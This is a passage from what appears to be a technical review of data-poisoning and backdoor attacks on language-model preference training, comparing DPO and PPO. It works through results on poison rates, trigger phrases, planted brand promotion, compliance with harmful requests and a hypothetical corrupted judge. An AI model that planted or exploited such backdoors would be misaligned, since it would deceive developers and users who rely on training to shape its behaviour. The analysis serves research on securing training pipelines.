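An uncorrupted reward can even reinforce a brand preference. In another test on Qwen, the server added a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a 3D printer maker, to its correct answers, along with a request that the model copy it. The model was rewarded for the correct answer, but training reinforced the whole response, including the recommendation. On 103 new questions about which 3D printer to buy, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, even when the model didn't contact the server. The same attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the recommendation as advertising and refused to copy it, so training had no copied recommendation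 to reinforce.

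## Whether the model already produces the behaviour

Online training can reward only what the policy writes, so a tampered judge can rarely reward a behaviour that the policy almost never shows. DPO avoids this problem when its data already contains the target answers. So when two experiments disagree about which route is more exposed to backdoors, the first thing to compare is how often each policy showed the target behaviour before preference training.

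### The push on a rare answer

Suppose the policy can answer a prompt containing "by next Tuesday" only with plain advice or with praise for Larkfield. It praises Larkfield with probability $p$, and praise gets a reward $d$ points higher than plain advice. In online training, as before, the average push on the log-odds of praise, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is $p(1-p)\,d$. Training therefore almost stops when the behaviour is rare. With $p$ at 0.001 and $d$ at 1, the push is about 0.001, 250 times weaker than at $p=0.5$.

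In DPO, the attacker's pair already contains both answers. With only two answers, the difference between their log-probabilities is $z$, so the DPO loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})\big)$, where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds under the reference model. The push on $z$ is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

At the first step $z$ equals $z_{\text{ref}}$, so the push is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 with beta at 0.1. It doesn't depend on $p$.

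The table shows how long each kind of training would take to raise praise to 50% of answers, in units where a push of 1 moves the log-odds by 1. The times are for $d = 1$, a DPO beta of 0.1, and online training with no KL penalty.

| Starting frequency | Online training | DPO on fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 47 |
| 1% | 108 | 104 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 169 |

The comparison within each row depends on the learning rates, which differ in practice, and on the values of $d$ and beta. The trend down each column is more reliable. Cutting the starting frequency by a factor of 100 makes online training about 76 times slower but DPO less than four times slower.

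DPO's advantage here comes from its fixed pairs rather than its loss. In online DPO, the policy writes both answers, and a pair contains one answer of each kind with probability $2p(1-p)$. Only those pairs push the policy towards Larkfield, so the average push at the start is $2p(1-p)\times\beta/2$, or $\beta p(1-p)$. A rare behaviour is then as hard to reinforce as with PPO. Standard DPO would have the same problem if a developer collected all the answers from the policy before training. In the label-swapping experiments, other models had written the harmful answers, so the data contained text that the policy might rarely have produced.

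GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With groups of eight and $p = 0.001$, the average push rises from about 0.001 to about 0.0026. But more than 99% of the groups contain no praise for Larkfield and so contribute nothing to the push.

### Rare samples and weak gradients

Taking more samples per prompt should help an attacker. If 8.1% of a policy's answers show a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 samples is $1-(1-0.081)^{32}$, or about 93%. At 1.1% the chance is about 30%. In the best-of-32 experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues, mentions of Coca-Cola started at 8.1% in the attack meant to promote it and became universal. The attack meant to disparage Pfizer started with mentions of the company at 1.1%, and they never rose much. These percentages describe top-ranked answers, so the rates among all samples may have differed.

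A shortage of target answers among the samples can't explain every failure, though. Only 0.6% of answers mentioned Pfizer negatively at the start, but if that rate applies to all samples, roughly 7,700 of the 44,000 prompts would still have produced at least one such answer among their 32 samples in the first round. Negative mentions of Shell on the Reddit data started at 5.3%, which gives each prompt an 82% chance of producing at least one, yet they became rarer. Negative mentions of Antifa on Anthropic's data started at only 1.9% and reached 55.7%. In best-of-N training, the reward model also has to rank the target answer above the other 31.

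Even perfect sampling would leave another obstacle. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of the two-answer result. Let $V(x)$ be the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the reward across the answers the policy would give. Then

$$\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,s^{2/3}$$

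where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. If nearly all of a policy's answers to a prompt earn the same reward, training barely changes the policy on that prompt, even when the reward is poor. Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for PPO. In the kettle example, $s$ equals $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.03 when $p$ is 0.001 and $d$ is 1.

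Optimisers such as Adam don't solve this, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with a weak gradient still contribute little to it compared with the others. In a poisoning attack, the triggered prompts would be the ones with weak gradients, and most of each batch would be ordinary prompts.

To rule out a lack of samples as the cause, Razin and colleagues used small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient from the reward for every possible label. They first trained each model to give the correct label a very low probability on some inputs. Reinforcement learning then made little progress on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

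They also found that a supervised stage before PPO remedied this. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when it followed a supervised stage. Raising the learning rate or making the policy's answers more random didn't help. A supervised stage with only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps led to 96% of the final reward achieved with a full one. These experiments involved no attacker, but they suggest that a few examples planted in the supervised data could make a corrupted reward far more effective.

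The backdoor that Lai and colleagues amplified with clean rewards grew rapidly after a long wait, as expected. At the batch size they list, Qwen3-8B wrote about 9,200 answers in the 144 steps before it first contacted the attacker's server. A starting frequency of 0.2%, the top of the range they report, would have produced about 18 contacts by then, so the true frequency was almost certainly much lower. A developer who stopped training at step 140 would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

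### DPO and PPO on the same preference data

Sanderson and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two routes in June 2026, applying DPO and PPO to the same preference data after the same kind of supervised training. They used Llama 3 8B and the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. The preference data were the harmless-base pairs that Rando and Tramèr had used. No AI judge took part, and Sanderson and colleagues themselves tampered with randomly chosen pairs by adding a trigger to the prompt and swapping the labels.

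The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." After training, the researchers gave each model 250 harmful requests that were not in its training data, with and without the trigger, and read the answers. They counted an attack as successful when the model agreed to the request, and as a failure when it refused or produced nonsense.

The supervised data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary instructions. Before preference training, a model trained on the clean version complied with almost no harmful requests, but poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) was enough to make it comply with more than 90% of triggered requests. Sanderson and colleagues could therefore start preference training with a model that rarely complied or with one that usually complied when triggered.

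The most detailed DPO results are for Qwen3 1.7B. The example counts in the table assume that all of the roughly 42,500 harmless-base pairs were used.

| Poisoned share of refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Tampered examples in total | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | About 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | About 850 | 100% |
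| 0.5% | 1% | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | About 300 | 60.8% |

DPO took the model from almost no compliance to complete compliance without poisoned supervised data. This would be expected if DPO pushes the model toward a behaviour equally hard however often the model already produces it. Poisoning the supervised data as well reduced the number of preference pairs needed and made the backdoor appear earlier in training.

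Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better to split it between the two stages. But they measure the budget by adding percentages of two sets, one more than nine times the size of the other. Splitting looks even better when the budget is counted in examples, because about 450 tampered examples had slightly more effect than 640 tampered pairs. Sanderson and colleagues also describe the last row as a larger budget that achieved less, but it contains the fewest tampered examples of the three successful combinations below 2%.

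With PPO, by contrast, poisoning the reward model alone gave a success rate near zero, even with 5% of the pairs poisoned. Also poisoning 2% of the refusals in the supervised data made the attack work in the larger models.

One of their figures maps PPO success rates for different combinations of supervised and reward-model poison. The caption gives the model as Qwen3 1.7B, but they describe that model in the text as entirely resistant to the PPO attack, and a separate figure confirms this. The successful results probably belong to another model.

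The results for Llama 3 8B are clearly labelled and show the same pattern. Clean-reward scores for triggered and untriggered answers separated only when both the supervised data and the reward model were poisoned. With 5% reward-model poison, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals was enough to produce a clear gap. Roughly 2,100 swapped pairs therefore had no visible effect until the supervised data also contained about two dozen harmful answers. Those answers probably helped the attacker in the same way that Razin and colleagues' short supervised stage helped ordinary training.

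Qwen3 1.7B is the main case that starting frequency does not explain. With 2% of the refusals poisoned, it should often have given harmful answers to triggered requests when PPO began. But even when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 10% of the reward model's pairs, Qwen3 1.7B's triggered and untriggered answers received nearly the same scores after PPO. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A small reward model might not learn to reverse its preference when the trigger is present, or a small policy might not learn to distinguish triggered requests from ordinary ones. Testing the corrupted reward model on triggered pairs would help show which explanation is right.

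### Two attackers with different triggers

Another experiment with Llama 3 8B tests whether being able to comply is enough. Sanderson and colleagues imagined two attackers unaware of each other. The first poisoned 1% of the refusals with one trigger. The second used a different trigger and poisoned either 1% of the DPO pairs or 3% of the reward model's pairs.

After DPO, the second attacker's trigger lowered the average clean-reward score from 1.14 to −5.23. After PPO, the same trigger had an almost negligible effect, although the second attacker had poisoned three times as many pairs. The first attacker had already taught the model to comply with harmful requests, but only in response to the first attacker's own trigger. Whether a backdoor succeeds under PPO seems to depend on how often the policy shows the behaviour when the attacker's own trigger is present.

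This is also the closest thing to a direct comparison of DPO and PPO in a model that isn't resistant to the PPO attack. It supports the claim that DPO passes on a new trigger more easily than PPO does.

### How clean training removes a backdoor

In all four models, both DPO and PPO with clean preference data reduced a backdoor from the supervised stage to almost nothing. The clean data contained no triggered prompts, so PPO could not directly penalise harmful answers to them. The models' refusals of requests without the trigger must have generalised to requests with it.

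This supports the idea that PPO filters out triggers because training on ordinary prompts removes harmful answers before a corrupted reward model can reinforce them.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor rather than erasing it, because poisoning the preference data brings it back. Their tests suggest a limit to this. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with supervised learning, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned 5% of the reward model's training pairs in every run.

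| Stages poisoned, besides the reward model | Result after PPO |
|---|---|
| Supervised data only | Backdoor largely absent |
| DPO pairs only | Clear backdoor |
| Supervised data and DPO pairs | Clear backdoor |

In the first case, the clean DPO stage suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that the corrupted reward model couldn't restore it. This is possible because, under the formula for the push, even a strong preference for harmful answers has little effect once those answers are rare enough.

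A backdoor planted by DPO survived into PPO, where the corrupted reward model could reinforce it. The KL penalty may also have helped, because it keeps the new policy close to PPO's reference model, which in this pipeline is the DPO-trained policy that already has the backdoor. Every run used a corrupted reward model, so these results don't show whether a backdoor from DPO would survive PPO with a clean one.

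If a developer uses both DPO and PPO, an attacker can combine the two routes. Poisoned DPO data can train the model to produce the behaviour often enough for an attack through PPO to reinforce it, when the model would otherwise produce it too rarely.

### Differences in the training settings

Sanderson and colleagues used the same data for both routes but different training settings.

| Setting | DPO | PPO |
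|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | Low-rank adapters only |
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00008 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |

The difference in beta could matter a great deal. At the ideal optimum, training multiplies the odds of the target behaviour by $e^{d/\beta}$. For a behaviour with a starting frequency of 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, the calculation is

$$\beta=0.1:\quad \frac{0.001\,e^{10}}{0.999+0.001\,e^{10}}\approx 96\%$$

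$$\beta=0.3:\quad \frac{0.001\,e^{3.33}}{0.999+0.001\,e^{3.33}}\approx 3\%$$

With these numbers, the difference in beta alone would make DPO look highly vulnerable and PPO almost immune, even if both methods found the ideal policy.

A higher beta has much less effect on behaviours that are already common. If the behaviour starts at a frequency of 50% and the reward gap is the same, the optimal policy shows it about 97% of the time even with beta at 0.3. So a high beta, meaning a strong KL penalty, could explain why poisoning the reward model failed by itself in the PPO experiments but succeeded after poisoned supervised training. These results also fit the idea that the policy needs to sample the behaviour.

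But how much beta matters depends on the size of the reward gap. With beta at 0.3, a gap of 2 would raise the optimum from 3% to 44%, and a gap of 3 would raise it to 96%. In the experiment with two attackers, a clean reward model scored the harmful answers after DPO more than six points below the ordinary ones. If a corrupted reward model reversed even half of that gap, the higher beta would make little difference at the optimum. The penalty is therefore a good explanation only if the corrupted reward model's preference for harmful answers was weak.

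The effect of adapters is harder to assess. They evidently don't prevent the attack. Sanderson and colleagues raised PPO's learning rate to make adapter training perform like full training, and PPO passed on a backdoor in the larger models when they had poisoned the supervised data. But earlier results suggest that training all the weights may make DPO more vulnerable. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 by DPO with adapters and the same beta of 0.1, and saw a clear backdoor only when they poisoned about 4% to 5% of the pairs at random. Sanderson and colleagues got a 92.8% success rate at 1.5%. The models, the supervised data and the triggers also differed, so the adapters may not be responsible.

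Running DPO with adapters and a beta of 0.3 on the same data would show how much of the gap comes from these settings. Until then, the comparison is good evidence that DPO can plant a behaviour the policy almost never shows, but weaker evidence about how much more poison PPO would need under equal conditions.

### Reconciling the results with the 2023 experiment

Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that their PPO attack also works when the supervised data are clean, which seems to contradict the finding that reward-model poison fails by itself. Both results may hold, because the policies probably differed in how often they produced the behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning.

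Rando and Tramèr took their supervised data from Anthropic's conversations and did not add thousands of refusals. The answer labelled as chosen in those conversations is only the safer of two, and it may not refuse at all. In one pair that Sanderson and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for help with an ambush and the chosen reply is a muddled admission of ignorance. A policy trained to imitate such replies could easily comply with some harmful requests, with or without a trigger.

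Rando and Tramèr's baseline results support the same conclusion. PPO with a clean reward model substantially raised the clean-reward scores of their supervised models, so those models must still have been giving some lower-scoring answers. If 5% of their models' answers were harmful, compared with 0.1% for Sanderson and colleagues' models, the same reward gap would push Rando and Tramèr's models about 48 times harder. These percentages are illustrative, since neither group reports the share of harmful samples at the start of PPO after clean supervised training.

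The same reasoning applies to a tampered judge that rewards answers the policy generates during training. A judge that prefers long answers, or praise for a famous brand, would have examples to reward from the first step, but one that prefers praise for Larkfield, a brand absent from the policy's earlier training data, would have almost none unless someone had also put Larkfield into the supervised data.

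## Whether a preference learned by DPO turns into generated text

DPO trains the policy to rank one answer above another, but a policy can rank the Larkfield answer higher without ever writing it. This can happen because the probability that the rejected answer loses may go to any of the countless other answers the model can write, instead of to the chosen one. Poisoning experiments with DPO differ widely in how much of a learned preference appears in the model's text.

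In all the attacks below, the researchers tampered with the preference data directly instead of using a corrupted judge. Each poison rate is the share of the preference data they tampered with.

### A growing margin and a shrinking answer

Suppose a user mentions "by next Tuesday", and the judge compares a pair of answers that both recommend a new kettle. One briefly suggests a Larkfield, and the other strongly promotes a rival brand. The tampered judge picks the Larkfield answer. The policy could also explain the vinegar method, an answer that isn't in the pair.

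Suppose too that training can adjust only one number, $s$, which makes the policy less inclined to sell things. Each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{a_y s}$, where $a_y$ is −2 for the rival, −1 for Larkfield and 2 for the vinegar method. Raising $s$ widens Larkfield's lead over the rival, so DPO raises it. With beta at 0.1, the results are:

| $s$ | Rival brand (rejected) | Larkfield (chosen) | Vinegar method | Odds of Larkfield against rival | DPO loss |
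|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 6.6% | 89.3% | 1.6 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 97.8% | 2.7 | 0.644 |

The loss falls and the margin grows as expected, but the policy almost stops recommending Larkfield. A DPO update is guaranteed to work as usually described, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, only if the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a neural network, answers share parameters, so an update on two of them also changes the probabilities of the others.

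Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. The chosen answers become less likely on average even as training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Displacement would not hinder someone planting a backdoor if the probability went to other answers that praise Larkfield.

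Training on a single prompt with one-word answers was enough to lower the probability of the chosen word by at least 21 percentage points in every run. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

Their explanation resembles the kettle example. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and stores another list for each possible next word. The better a word's list matches the hidden embedding, the more likely that word is. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction found by subtracting the rejected word's list from the chosen word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their lists share, and the remainder may match an unrelated or opposite word better than the chosen one.

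For longer answers, the theory leads to a similarity score, CHES. With $H^{+}$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $H^{-}$ for the sum along the rejected one,

$$\text{CHES} = H^{+}\cdot H^{-} - \lVert H^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

A higher CHES score should mean more displacement. In tests on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, CHES ranked the subsets in exactly the same order as displacement did. Chosen answers became more likely in the low-scoring subsets and much less likely in the high-scoring ones.

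Displacement can also produce harmful answers without an attacker. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt, used an honest judge model to label refusals, and trained the model by DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, as did using answers from a varied set of other models.

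Later work supports the link between displacement and similar answers but adds little about where the lost probability goes. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data. It points out that common ways of building preference datasets, such as having GPT-4 choose between different models' answers to one prompt, tend to produce similar pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single training step and finds that DPO raises an answer's likelihood when the answer truly wins more often than the model's current scores imply. In that analysis, an answer missing from the data receives no update, whereas in Razin and colleagues' account a missing answer can gain the most probability.

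### Preferences learned and answers written

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both the learned preference and the generated text. Their trigger was any prompt about AI, which was meant to make the model express an unsolicited negative view of AI. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed such a view and the rejected one gave similar information without it. They poisoned 10% of the pairs and trained two models with DPO for one epoch, starting from public models whose supervised training was clean.

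| | Pythia 2.8B, before | Pythia 2.8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model finds the chosen answer more likely | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Attack success rate on new prompts about AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

The models learned almost all the planted preferences, but their generated text seldom reflected them. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO optimises a comparison between answers and doesn't directly make the chosen answer more likely.

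That is plausible, but some of the gap may be a failure to generalise, because the preference figures come from pairs the models had trained on and the success rates come from prompts they had never seen. The preference figures also don't reflect how large an answer's lead in probability is, so an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as preferred over one with a one-in-two-billion chance. Measuring preferences on new pairs, and tracking whether the chosen answers became more likely, would help separate these explanations.

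Qwen2.5's score on a test of ordinary helpfulness rose from 58.2 to 76.5 in the same run, so weak training doesn't explain its result. The topic is also distinct enough to serve as a trigger. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues used supervised training to make Qwen2.5 3B label texts about AI as negative, and 100 poisoned examples out of 10,000 were enough to reach a success rate of at least 99%. But choosing a label is much easier than working an opinion into an open-ended answer. Each figure comes from a single run.

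Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, also found small effects with DPO. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the model's answers but can't edit those answers. The user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one. In the DPO test, the false statement was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. The training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

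The paper reports an effect of 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in free text. The multiple-choice figure is ambiguous. The paper defines success as a shift in probability towards the false option and describes the 11% as "relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which suggests a rise of 11 percentage points. But it also reports that the model already picked the false option 5% of the time before training. If the 11% is the same rate after training, the attack added only six points. The 5% for free text is the share of answers that GPT-4o classified as poisoned.

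Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, a related method that learns from ratings of single answers. That is hard to accept for multiple-choice questions, because the same attack under KTO made the model pick the false option 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompts. In free text, KTO also had little effect, and only 16% of answers described wags as real even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned. Yet 200 poisoned examples were enough to put an insecure setting into 60% of the model's code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already knows is easier than teaching it a new claim that contradicts its existing knowledge.

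The claim about wags has no hidden trigger, so these results concern planted beliefs more than backdoors. They show that answers to multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model will write unprompted.

### Twenty-two models and four names

The low figures aren't typical of DPO in general. In *PoisonBench*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2025, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 models with DPO, with success ranging from almost none to near-total.

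One of their attacks aimed to make the model mention a particular name. They took 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's wider preference dataset, added the trigger question "What do you think?" to each prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini work the name into the chosen answer. They used clean data for supervised training. The table shows, for seven of the models, how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentioned the name when triggered than a clean model did.

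| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |

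Larger models were not reliably harder to poison. The larger Llama 2 model was much harder to poison than the smaller one, but Qwen2.5 14B was much easier to poison than the 7B version.

Of the four names, Trump was the most common in the clean versions of both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but it was the most successful target in Llama and the least successful in Qwen. These results don't consistently support Fu and colleagues' suggestion that success may depend on how often a clean model already uses the name. They fit the calculation in which DPO's initial push doesn't depend on how often the model already shows the behaviour.

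The trigger mattered at least as much as the model. With Llama 3 8B and Tesla as the target, changing the trigger from "What do you think?" to SUDO raised the effect from 5.6 to 96.6 points. The clean model mentioned Tesla in only 5 of 8,552 answers, so DPO can turn a behaviour that is almost absent into one that appears nearly every time. Triggers that didn't fit the surrounding text generally worked best, perhaps because the ordinary data contains no conflicting examples.

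Poisoning the supervised data was even more effective. When Fu and colleagues planted the names there, average success rose from 42.5 to 95.3 points in Llama 3 8B and from 3.6 to 86.4 in the smaller Phi-2. Supervised training directly raises the probability of the planted text, so displacement can't interfere.

Another of their tests suggests that displacement isn't always what limits the attack on DPO. They swapped labels to make Llama 2 7B less helpful or less harmless when triggered, and compared DPO with four related methods. One of these, SLiC-HF, adds a supervised term that rewards the chosen answer directly. If displacement had been weakening the attack, the added term should have strengthened it, but success was about the same, at 28.4 for SLiC-HF and 30.0 for DPO. The two losses also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

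Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found a roughly log-linear relationship: the logarithm of how often the model mentions the name rises in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, with $f$ for the share of answers that mention it and $r$ for the poison rate,

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. They conclude that even a tiny amount of poison can change behaviour substantially, but the formula implies the opposite at low rates. At 0.1% poison, mentions would rise by only about 15%, from 0.06% of answers to 0.07%. The line can't continue indefinitely either. The fit for Trump in the same model, a looser one, predicts that at 3% poison the name would appear in 189% of answers.

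### Triggers absent from the training data

Inputs that the attacker never used can trigger a backdoor. In another test, Fu and colleagues added a line stating the current year to every prompt. The poisoned prompts, 3% of the total, gave 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave 2022 or 2023. Llama 3 8B's answers scored about 63 for helpfulness when the line gave any year from 2020 to 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. They scored 28 and 32 for 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in training, so the model had evidently learned something like "2024 or later" as the trigger.

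Rewording a trigger weakened it far more. A backdoor tied to "What do you think?" lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 48 points with that exact wording, by 19 with "What are your thoughts?" and by only 2 with "How do you see it?" In the year test, clean prompts showed the model where the trigger stopped applying, but the data had no such examples for paraphrases.

An attacker can make a backdoor respond to a wider range of wordings by varying the triggers during training. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give harmful answers whenever a violent request had an angry tone, whatever the wording. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of angry sentences and selected representative ones by clustering. They then added these to violent prompts from the harmless-base data and swapped the labels. The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B after DPO.

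| Triggers used in training | Poison rate | Same triggers | New angry sentences | Inputs outside the target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUDO | 1% | 71.0% | 47.8% | 23.5% |
| 100 random angry sentences | 1% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 23.6% |
| 100 representative angry sentences | 1% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| SUDO | 10% | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| 2,000 random angry sentences | 10% | 82.6% | 63.4% | 28.1% |
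| 2,000 representative angry sentences | 10% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

With representative triggers, the backdoor worked as well on new angry sentences as on the old ones. It also worked on angry sentences about topics missing from the training set.

But a model poisoned only with SUDO, which is unrelated to anger, also gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests. So of the 72% success rate at 1% poison, only about 24 points came from training on representative angry sentences.

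Dutta and colleagues also ran the attack through PPO. With Gemma 2B, the attack's success rate on new angry sentences was 57.3% at 1% poison and 69.2% at 10%, compared with 61.7% and 76.0% under DPO. They interpret this as evidence that DPO is more vulnerable, but the difference is small, and PPO transferred a backdoor at a much lower poison rate than Rando and Tramèr needed. A likely reason is that Dutta and colleagues also used the poisoned data for supervised training.

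### Why DPO sometimes succeeds almost completely

Sanderson and colleagues' DPO attack reached 92.8% success with 1.5% of the pairs poisoned, while Wu and colleagues' reached at most 30% with 10% poisoned. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two groups were trying to plant different behaviours.

Sanderson and colleagues wanted their model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The model already followed ordinary instructions, so the attack only had to stop it from refusing. A model that refuses less has few alternatives to complying, and Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that training can shift probability from refusal to compliance even when nobody intends it. Displacement may therefore help an attacker who wants compliance, but it can't be the whole explanation, because clean preference data left the success rate at zero in Sanderson and colleagues'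 experiments.

A negative remark about AI is a much narrower target, because when the policy moves away from the rejected answer, it can move to any of countless normal answers without one. Wu and colleagues' pairs also differed in little besides the remark. Such similarity makes displacement more likely, though they didn't measure it. Praise for Larkfield would probably be a narrow target too.

The trigger probably contributed. Sanderson and colleagues used one fixed sentence, while Wu and colleagues' models had to recognise a topic in many forms.

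Differences in training strength are a less convincing explanation. Sanderson and colleagues trained all the model's weights and Wu and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, but Fu and colleagues got their 96.6-point effect with adapters and a single epoch. Longer training doesn't always solve the problem either, since Yi 1.5 9B still mentioned the planted names in fewer than 10% of its answers after five epochs.

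Sanderson and colleagues didn't need poisoned supervised data, but what that data contains may still matter. Training on thousands of refusals and thousands of helpful answers could leave a model with two well-separated ways of responding, which would make it easy for DPO to switch the model between them.

These results weaken the general claim that DPO is the route more vulnerable to backdoors. DPO learns tampered preferences readily, but how much they affect the generated text depends on the target, the trigger and the model. PPO has a safeguard against displacement that standard DPO lacks. If an update shifts probability to an unintended answer, the policy will start to write that answer, and the reward model will score it. A corrupted reward model would then push the policy back towards praise for Larkfield, if the policy still produces some. Online DPO allows a tampered judge to correct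 the policy in the same way.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues ran PPO on their poisoned data, so their low figures for DPO don't show that PPO would have produced higher ones.

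## What changes when the judge itself is corrupted

In most backdoor experiments so far, the attacker controls a small share of the preference pairs but can add a trigger to their prompts. A corrupted judge labels every pair but normally writes neither the prompts nor the answers, so it can favour a planted behaviour only when a prompt already contains the trigger and an answer to it shows the behaviour.

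A judge's poison rate is limited by how often the trigger appears and how often the judge has a real choice between answers. Results from experiments that swap 0.5% or 5% of the labels therefore apply to a judge only if it has the chance to corrupt a similar share.

### Counting a judge's chances

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 50,000 prompts, of which 100 (0.2%) contain the phrase "by next Tuesday". Regardless of the prompt, 1% of the candidate answers praise Larkfield. When the phrase is present, the tampered judge always prefers answers that praise Larkfield.

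With fixed pairs, the judge can favour praise only if exactly one of the two answers contains it. The probability of this is $2\times0.01\times0.99$, or about 2% per pair, so we expect about two such pairs in the whole dataset. There is a 14% chance that there are none.

Suppose that in online training the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and training makes three passes through the prompts. The judge then scores 300 groups of answers to triggered prompts. If the policy keeps praising Larkfield 1% of the time throughout training, the chance that a group contains at least one answer with praise is $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%, so about 23 of the 300 groups would contain one.

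The table also covers the judge that rewards the word "splendid", which we assume appears in 1% of answers, and a judge whose trigger phrase never appears in the prompts.

| Judge's trigger | Fixed pairs | Online, one pass | Online, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in 0.2% of prompts | 2 pairs | 8 groups | 23 groups |
| Word in 1% of answers | 990 pairs | 3,900 groups | 11,600 groups |
| Phrase in no prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

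Online training gives the judge more chances to favour Larkfield simply because it evaluates more answers. Over three passes it evaluates 2,400 answers to triggered prompts, compared with 200 in the fixed pairs. Training on the fixed pairs for three epochs repeats the same two answers to each prompt, whereas each online pass generates new ones. A DPO developer could give the judge almost as many chances by collecting 24 answers to each prompt and pairing the one the judge ranks highest with the one it ranks lowest. About 21 of those pairs would favour Larkfield.

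The trigger in the answer gets about 500 times as many chances because it doesn't depend on the prompt, but what the policy learns from it isn't a backdoor. A rarer word would get far fewer chances. If it appeared in one answer in a million, it would have a 10% chance of reaching the judge in the fixed pairs and would reach it about once, on average, in three online passes.

If the phrase never appears in the prompts, more samples and passes make no difference. But the judge still has its backdoor, which could take effect in a later training run with different prompts.

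Honest verdicts also counteract the attack. Among the 49,900 prompts without the phrase, about 990 fixed pairs contain exactly one answer that praises Larkfield, and a fair judge would usually reject that answer. The policy is therefore trained on nearly 500 times as many honest verdicts against praise as corrupted verdicts in favour of it. The ratio is the same in online training, because extra samples increase both kinds of verdict by the same factor.

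### Which results on poisoned labels carry over

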